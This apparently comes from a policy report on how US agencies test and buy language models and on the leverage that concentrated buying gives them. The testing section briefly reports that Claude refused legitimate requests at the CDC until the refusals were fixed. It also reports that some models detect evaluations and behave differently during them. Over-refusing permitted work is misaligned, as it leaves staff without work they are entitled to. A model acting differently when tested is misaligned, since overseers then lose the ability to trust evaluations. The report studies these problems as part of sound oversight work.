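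The agency can save work by testing both versions on the same files. In the best case, where the new version fails on every file the old one failed on and on some others too, about 800 files would be enough. Large changes are much easier to detect. In the earlier example of a $2 million order, the share of improper requests that the chatbot answered rose from 5 to 20 percent, which an agency could detect with about 75 prompts per version.

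An AI grader can reduce the hours spent grading, but its mistakes increase the number of prompts needed. If the grader wrongly fails 2 percent of good summaries, the two versions will appear to fail about 3 and 4 percent of the time instead of 1 and 2 percent. Detecting the difference then takes about 5,500 prompts per version. Frequent testing also creates false alarms. An agency that runs a separate comparison every month at the 5 percent level has about a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changes. The agency would do better to respond to an alarm with a larger test than to treat it as proof of a breach.

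### Agents, rare failures and changing settings

The calculations so far treat each answer as a separate trial. An agent carries out a task in many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has a 1 percent chance of ruining the task, the whole task fails about 18 percent of the time. At 2 percent per step, it fails about 33 percent of the time. These figures are rough because real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, but an agent that scores well on single answers can still fail many long tasks. Each trial also costs more. To test an agent that can change benefit records, the agency has to build a realistic copy of its database, because it cannot let the agent experiment on real claimants.

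Measuring rare failures requires very large samples. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chatbot discloses a protected address in fewer than one request in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 representative requests with no disclosures. Red-teaming can find such a failure with less testing because the testers look for it deliberately. But a successful attack shows only that the failure is possible, not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

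A result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, documents and filters that the agency tested. Three system prompts and two filter settings make six combinations, so the agency would need 1,800 trials in total to establish the 1 percent limit for each. Researchers have also found that some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them, so a good score can overstate how well a model behaves in normal use.

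Zava advises buyers to try out their testing access during the pilot, because results from a separate connection to the model would not show how the service that staff will use behaves. If an agency doesn't discover that its access is broken until a new version arrives, it will spend much of its 15 or 30 days of evaluation time on a technical problem.

### Attestation, buyer tests and independent assessors

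The cheapest way to check a model is to ask the vendor for an attestation, a formal statement that it has met a requirement. Attestations can cover things a buyer can't see, such as how the developer trained the model or what its internal tests found, and they can make the vendor liable for false statements. But an honest vendor can attest only to what it has examined, and it has little reason to look hard for failures it would then have to report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs solely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Researchers' scoring of the GovAI Coalition's vendor FactSheets supports that warning, as more than half of those scored contained no performance results.

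An agency that runs its own tests gets evidence of how the system performs on the agency's work. It can keep its questions private, repeat them after every update and include the cases that matter most to claimants. Zava recommends that buyers keep control of both the test cases and how answers are judged. GAO's audit shows that few agencies have the staff for this. Even a well-staffed agency cannot use a model's answers to find out when the developer first discovered a problem.

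An independent assessor would have access to the vendor's internal records. Under the established FedRAMP process, a cloud company hires an accredited outside assessor to examine its security controls, and federal agencies can reuse the results. This suits shared contracts because one careful assessment can serve many buyers. But the company pays the assessor, who may be lenient to avoid losing a customer.

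FedRAMP's method is hard to apply to a model's behavior. Security assessors work from a long written list of controls, and AI testing has no universal equivalent. Approval at FedRAMP's High level can also take far longer than the 61 days' notice that Anthropic gave before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a version of a model could be retired before the assessor had finished checking it.

An assessor could instead examine the vendor's procedures to see whether the company runs the same safety tests before every release, keeps the results and sends its notices on time. With access to internal records, an assessor could find out whether a developer identified a problem on March 5 and told its customers on April 8, which an agency testing from outside could not. Knowing those dates would make GSA's seven-day notice much easier to enforce.

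An agency that can afford only one method does best to run its own tests, because claimants depend on how the chatbot handles their files, not on how well the vendor documents its procedures. Testing it on even 300 well-chosen files would reveal a serious decline. Independent assessment is most useful for checking whether vendors disclose what they know, and it makes more sense for GSA to arrange it once than for each ordering agency to do so. Attestations work best as a starting point for either kind of check.

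### The enforcement record

It is unconfirmed whether any federal agency has used a contract remedy because of a deployed language model's answers. Such remedies include suspension, termination for cause, and a cure notice, which is a formal warning that the vendor must fix a failure or risk termination. GAO describes no such case among its 13 acquisitions, and Will reported none when GSA issued the clause.

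This is weak evidence that none has occurred. By early December 2026, GSA's clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks. Agencies do not routinely publish cure notices, and an office that is unhappy with a chatbot can let the order lapse. Terminations for cause are easier to trace because agencies must report them to a federal database of contractor records, but a short entry may not show that the dispute was about a model's answers. GAO found that agencies also kept poor records of acquisitions they had discontinued, so officials may not know why a colleague stopped using a product.

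Several known cases come close to an agency removing a deployed model because its output broke the contract. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi because of the president's order, not because of anything Claude had written. GSA had earlier kept Grok off the platform, but Grok was not yet in use there. Veterans Affairs dropped SoKat because of its performance and cost, with no reported claim that the vendor had broken the contract.

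Anthropic's work to fix Claude's refusals at the CDC is the clearest example of an agency getting a company to change a deployed model's behavior. There is no sign that anyone invoked a contract remedy. Anthropic wanted the CDC to use its product, and CDC staff could show the company exactly which requests had failed.

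## Whether concentrated buying gives governments leverage

Leverage is a buyer's ability to make a vendor act differently than it otherwise would. By that definition, Anthropic's work on Claude's refusals at the CDC is weak evidence of leverage, because Anthropic had its own reasons to fix the product. A signed contract term is also weak evidence if the vendor was already doing what the term requires.

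A vendor can respond to a government's demands in three ways. The easiest is to change the paperwork, for instance by accepting new terms or publishing a longer system card. A vendor can also change a version that only governments use, perhaps with a different system prompt or filter. The hardest is to change the model that everyone uses, and only this change directly affects the general public.

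Governments have obtained their own contract terms and separate versions of products. OpenAI's latest agreement with GSA incorporates the agency's AI terms, as GSA (2026) announced in September. Anthropic sells Claude for Government, a separate version with security approval at FedRAMP's High level. It has nearly the same features as the commercial product, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). No documented case has been found in which a purchasing term made a developer change its general model.

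### Where a buyer's power comes from

A buyer has power over a seller when it accounts for a large share of the seller's sales, can switch to another supplier, and can credibly threaten to do so. A buyer that provides half of a company's revenue still has a weak position if nobody else makes the product, or if others do but the company knows that the buyer's staff would refuse to switch.

Shared contracts mainly increase the buyer's share of sales. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, told a webinar in summer 2026 that when agencies buy separately, "we ultimately end up losing leverage", according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, thinks the government has already lost its leverage because of the steep discounts GSA negotiated. They could both be right, because a single agreement gives GSA more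 sales to bargain with, but GSA's threat to drop a product becomes less believable as more employees come to rely on it through that agreement.

### Federal money beside vendors' revenue

GSA's OneGov program first offered AI products at prices close to zero. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Anthropic matched that price. A GSA official said that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access. At $1 an order, the vendors would have earned about $120 in total.

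The $1 offers ended in autumn 2026. *Buy SI*, a GSA price list, gives the prices as of November 25 ("SI" is the government's new abbreviation for "super intelligence"). Agencies get 50 percent off OpenAI's charges until December 2028 and 40 percent off Anthropic's until January 2029. Both companies now bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and neither requires a minimum purchase. Google still charges $0.47 per agency, xAI $0.42, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, $0.25, but these offers all expire by March 2027.

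The Pentagon's 2025 agreements involve far more money. The awards, covered in Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), capped what the department could spend with each company but did not commit it to spending that amount. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

Even the full ceiling is small compared with the companies' sales. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports about $10 billion for OpenAI. If the Pentagon had spent all $200 million with Anthropic in that quarter, it would have provided about 1.2 percent of the company's revenue.

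Anthropic expects the discounts in its October agreement with GSA to save the government $1 billion. If that figure covers the whole agreement, a 40 percent discount implies that governments would pay $1.5 billion for purchases worth $2.5 billion at list prices, or roughly $167 million a quarter over about nine quarters. The forecast comes from a promotional announcement. It probably includes purchases by states and cities, which can also use the discount, so federal agencies' share would be smaller.

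| Government purchase | Money per quarter | Share of the vendor's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 OneGov orders at $1 each, all in one quarter | $120 | Effectively zero |
| A $200 million Pentagon ceiling, all spent in one quarter | $200 million | 1.2% of Anthropic's; 2% of OpenAI's |
| The same ceiling spread over Anthropic's two-year term | $25 million | 0.15% of Anthropic's |
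| Anthropic's new OneGov agreement, based on its own savings estimate | About $167 million | 1% of Anthropic's |

These figures help explain why a developer would rather build a government version than change its main model. If a change to the main model drove away 1 percent of Anthropic's business, the company would lose $170 million a quarter, about as much as the new agreement might bring in.

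We found no public total of what the federal government has actually spent on each developer's models. When an agency buys a model through a reseller or a cloud company, the payment usually appears under that company's name. In the newsletter All-Source Intelligence, Poulson reported one of the few specific figures, a $3.5 million contract for OpenAI to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command.

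Broader counts give much larger numbers but measure something different. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) attributed 1,319 of 1,743 federal AI contracts to the Pentagon, which held $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent, of the contracts' total potential value. All other agencies, which are GSA's main customers for AI, held only about $1 billion. Potential value is the most the government might pay, and much of it could go to consultants and engineers. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) selected contracts whose descriptions mentioned AI, which would miss a ChatGPT subscription recorded simply as software.

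### Cheap access and the cost of leaving

A vendor may have its own reasons for selling its product for $1. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* suggested that AI companies wanted steady revenue and political influence. Federal acquisition rules have long warned against "buying-in", in which a company bids below cost and later recovers the loss from a customer that can no longer easily leave.

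Tillipman argued in a March 2026 paper that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal". She thinks habit is the main obstacle to leaving, since most people stay with a tool to avoid the nuisance of switching. She told the webinar that she would cry if she had to delete her Claude account and its projects. Employees who lose a tool may also keep using it without permission. In a Thomson Reuters survey that FedScoop cited, 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools their organization had not approved.

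The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On October 19, 2026, it announced that it would pay Anthropic to continue the service without inviting other bids (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). HHS claimed that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis. Several companies sell all of these, and Google was offering its version for $0.47. Tillipman read the notice as an admission that the department depended on Claude. HHS described the award as temporary and planned to hold a competition later, but after ten months of using Claude, it was unwilling to switch without more time.

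The same department had shown it could switch models when ordered to. After the president banned Anthropic's products in February, the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini. Replacing the model behind one chatbot is easier than changing the habits of a whole workforce. An agency that wants to make a credible threat to leave a vendor should therefore build its tools so that the model can be swapped, and keep its prompts and test questions in a form that works with other models.

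The renewals partly support Tillipman's prediction. An agency whose monthly use of Claude would cost $50,000 at list prices now pays $30,000, after paying almost nothing the year before. But GSA also got long-term discounts, and OpenAI waived a $15 monthly fee per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Agencies may find the new bills hard to predict. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors do not clearly explain how they count tokens.

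Because there is no minimum purchase, an agency can stop paying as soon as it dislikes the product, but GSA cannot offer a vendor guaranteed sales in return for stricter terms on testing or behavior.

Competition between developers helps the government most when it wants fewer restrictions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." But the slow uptake of xAI's Grok among civilian agencies suggests that the models are not perfect substitutes. The Pentagon also accepted the safety controls that OpenAI runs around its models. Tillipman (2026) argued that these controls might constrain the military more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted would have. In her view, the more serious failure is that the government cannot get adequate transparency and audit rights when it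 buys AI commercially.

### Approval, reputation and access to other markets

A vendor may accept a requirement for reasons other than federal revenue. Anthropic advertises that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude. A federal agreement can also lead to sales elsewhere. OpenAI's agreement is open to state, local and tribal governments, and the company says it expands access to about 23 million people. A vendor that loses federal approval can also lose business with private companies. For example, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic extends to the work contractors do for the department.

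Governments seem to have the most influence over products through security approval. GSA requires cloud AI services to have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it, and vendors have built government versions to qualify. Anthropic is now also seeking FedRAMP approval, at the Moderate level, for Claude Enterprise, the product it sells to companies. Any security improvement it makes to that shared product could also protect private customers. Vendors have good reasons to comply because one approval can serve many agencies, and private customers also want their data kept safe.

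Governments have had less success in making a developer give up a principle. Trump's ban was about as strong a threat as a buyer can make, and Anthropic still kept its two limits on military use. Its revenue that summer was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, according to Fortune's figures, and weekly use of Claude for Government has grown about eightfold since the ban in February. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but it could afford to refuse.

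Private customers and employees had more success influencing OpenAI. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, users organized a boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Within days, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman attributed the change to this backlash, not to formal legal review. She also questioned how much the promise would restrict the Pentagon, given the word "intentionally."

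### Three earlier purchasing programs

Government buying has affected safety and environmental standards before. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) canceled a rule that would have required cars to protect people automatically, with airbags or self-fastening belts. Its head, Raymond Peck, still wanted cars to have airbags. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes how he asked the big American manufacturers to offer them voluntarily and got no encouragement from General Motors or Chrysler. Ford was more interested, partly because it was still paying for an idle pilot plant. Peck and Ford's safety engineering director worked out a plan for GSA to request bids for 5,000 compact cars with driver's airbags.

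NHTSA paid Ford about $35 million for the cars, 1985 Tempos, at $7,000 each. The order equaled about 1.4 percent of the 350,000 Tempos and Topazes (a sister model) that an insurers' institute expected Ford to sell in 1986. Ford hoped private fleets would raise the total to 35,000. It also offered the airbag to the public for more than $800, but by February 1987 it had sold only 749 cars with one.

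The government's cars were more useful for testing airbags than for bringing about large-scale production. NHTSA recorded 167 crashes in its demonstration fleets in which airbags inflated, and knew of no airbag that had failed to work as designed. Large-scale production came with regulation. A 1984 federal rule made manufacturers phase in automatic protection, and in 1987 the government extended a concession for cars with an airbag only on the driver's side. While seeking that concession, Ford said it would make closer to a million such cars a year than half a million.

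Albaum gives Peck's efforts some credit for putting airbags on sale before the 1984 rule took effect. Albaum sat on the board of the insurers' institute, which campaigned for airbags, and admits he is not neutral. His figures suggest that GSA's order helped a willing manufacturer restart production but did not create a market.

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) found a larger effect for green buildings, using data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Some cities had required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually the private LEED certification, but did not require this of private developers. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and with similar rates of Toyota Prius ownership, which they used as a sign of environmental preferences. The cities with a purchasing rule had 2.1 more private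 LEED registrations a year, which the study estimates as a 30 percent increase. Neighboring cities without a rule also had a 12 percent increase.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and builders to learn the standard, and the architects and builders were waiting for customers. City projects guaranteed some demand, and the number of accredited professionals grew faster in cities with a rule. But the evidence is not conclusive. In a comparison of the same cities before and after they adopted a rule, the increase in private registrations was not statistically significant, although it was in neighboring cities. Cities that adopted a rule may also have differed from the others in ways that matching on size and Prius ownership could not capture.

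The evidence is much weaker for Energy Star computers. Energy Star is a federal label for efficient products, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that qualified for it. Simcoe and Toffel cite a 2003 work by Siemens suggesting that this preference encouraged innovation in efficient electronics. No estimate has been found of what manufacturers would have done without the order.

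### What carries over to language models

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where the government buys only a small share of a product, private buyers gain little from the standard, or the technology is already mature. They cite a figure showing that government accounted for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. Government probably provides only about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. By government's share of purchases, AI looks more like the airbag order than the green buildings.

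Some contract terms meet the condition on private benefits more easily than others. Certified green buildings earned rents 3 to 5 percent higher, so property developers had a reason to copy the cities. An insurance company that runs a chatbot on Claude would want accurate answers and advance notice of updates for the same reasons a benefits agency would. An AI developer could earn money by offering both to all its customers. It has less reason to give everyone a version designed around one administration's idea of neutrality.

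AI testing is still immature, so a government could also help settle on a standard. Developers won't prepare for a test until customers ask about it, which customers can't do until the test exists. If agencies all required the same published evaluation, developers and outside assessors would have a reason to invest in it. GSA's private evaluations can't serve as that standard, because companies can't adopt a test they haven't seen. However, a fixed pass mark on a published test may encourage vendors to aim just above it.

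AI differs from cars and buildings mainly in how easily a vendor can make a separate version for the government. Ford had to engineer an airbag into the Tempo, and could then sell the same design to anyone. An AI company can often satisfy an agency by adding a few sentences to the system prompt of the government version. This makes an agency's demand easier to accept but less likely to improve the product everyone else uses.

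### Buying as a form of regulation

Supporters of setting rules through purchasing can point to its speed, since GSA's clause went from first draft to mandatory text in less than eight months. Contract terms are also less coercive than a law, because a company that dislikes them can sell to other customers. And if the government doesn't write its own terms, it will often have to accept the vendor's. Even Tillipman, a leading critic of this approach, accepted that GSA's March draft addressed real problems, including weak testing rights and poor transparency. *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) objected that GSA had combined ordinary buyer protections with politically motivated conditions in one overloaded clause. A dispute over the political conditions could then delay or block the useful protections, though GSA later softened many of the terms she criticized.

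In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, she raised a broader objection about democratic accountability, arguing that agreements with individual companies lack the public debate and durability of statutes and bind only those who sign them. Press reports suggest that the Pentagon's deals with AI developers are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard federal contracting rules. If so, the government and each company negotiate the limits on military AI between themselves, often in private. The government usually interprets those limits first, and a company that disagrees may have to argue its case months after the disputed use.

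Federal purchasing has some democratic basis, because an elected president directs it and GSA took two rounds of public comments on its clause. But neither gives Congress a vote, and concentrated buying lets a few officials apply one administration's preferences to every major vendor. Contract terms on political content carry the greatest risk, because people outside government may use the same model.

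A new administration can also reverse purchasing rules quickly. Most of the chatbot terms in OMB's 2024 memo were in force for eleven days. A formal regulation is harder to cancel. When NHTSA dropped its airbag rule in 1981, insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately justified its decision. The 1984 rule followed. If GSA withdrew its AI clause, people who rely on agencies' chatbots would have no obvious way to challenge the decision.

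When contract terms are easy to reverse, officials who are still learning what works can fix a bad term without waiting for Congress. But easy reversal also weakens the government's leverage, because a developer can rewrite a disclosure form for a rule that may last two years but has little reason to redesign its main model.

Contracts are a sensible place for terms that protect the government as a customer, such as testing rights and notice of changes. Limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons need to bind every agency and supplier, including those that never agreed to them in a contract, and only legislation can do that.
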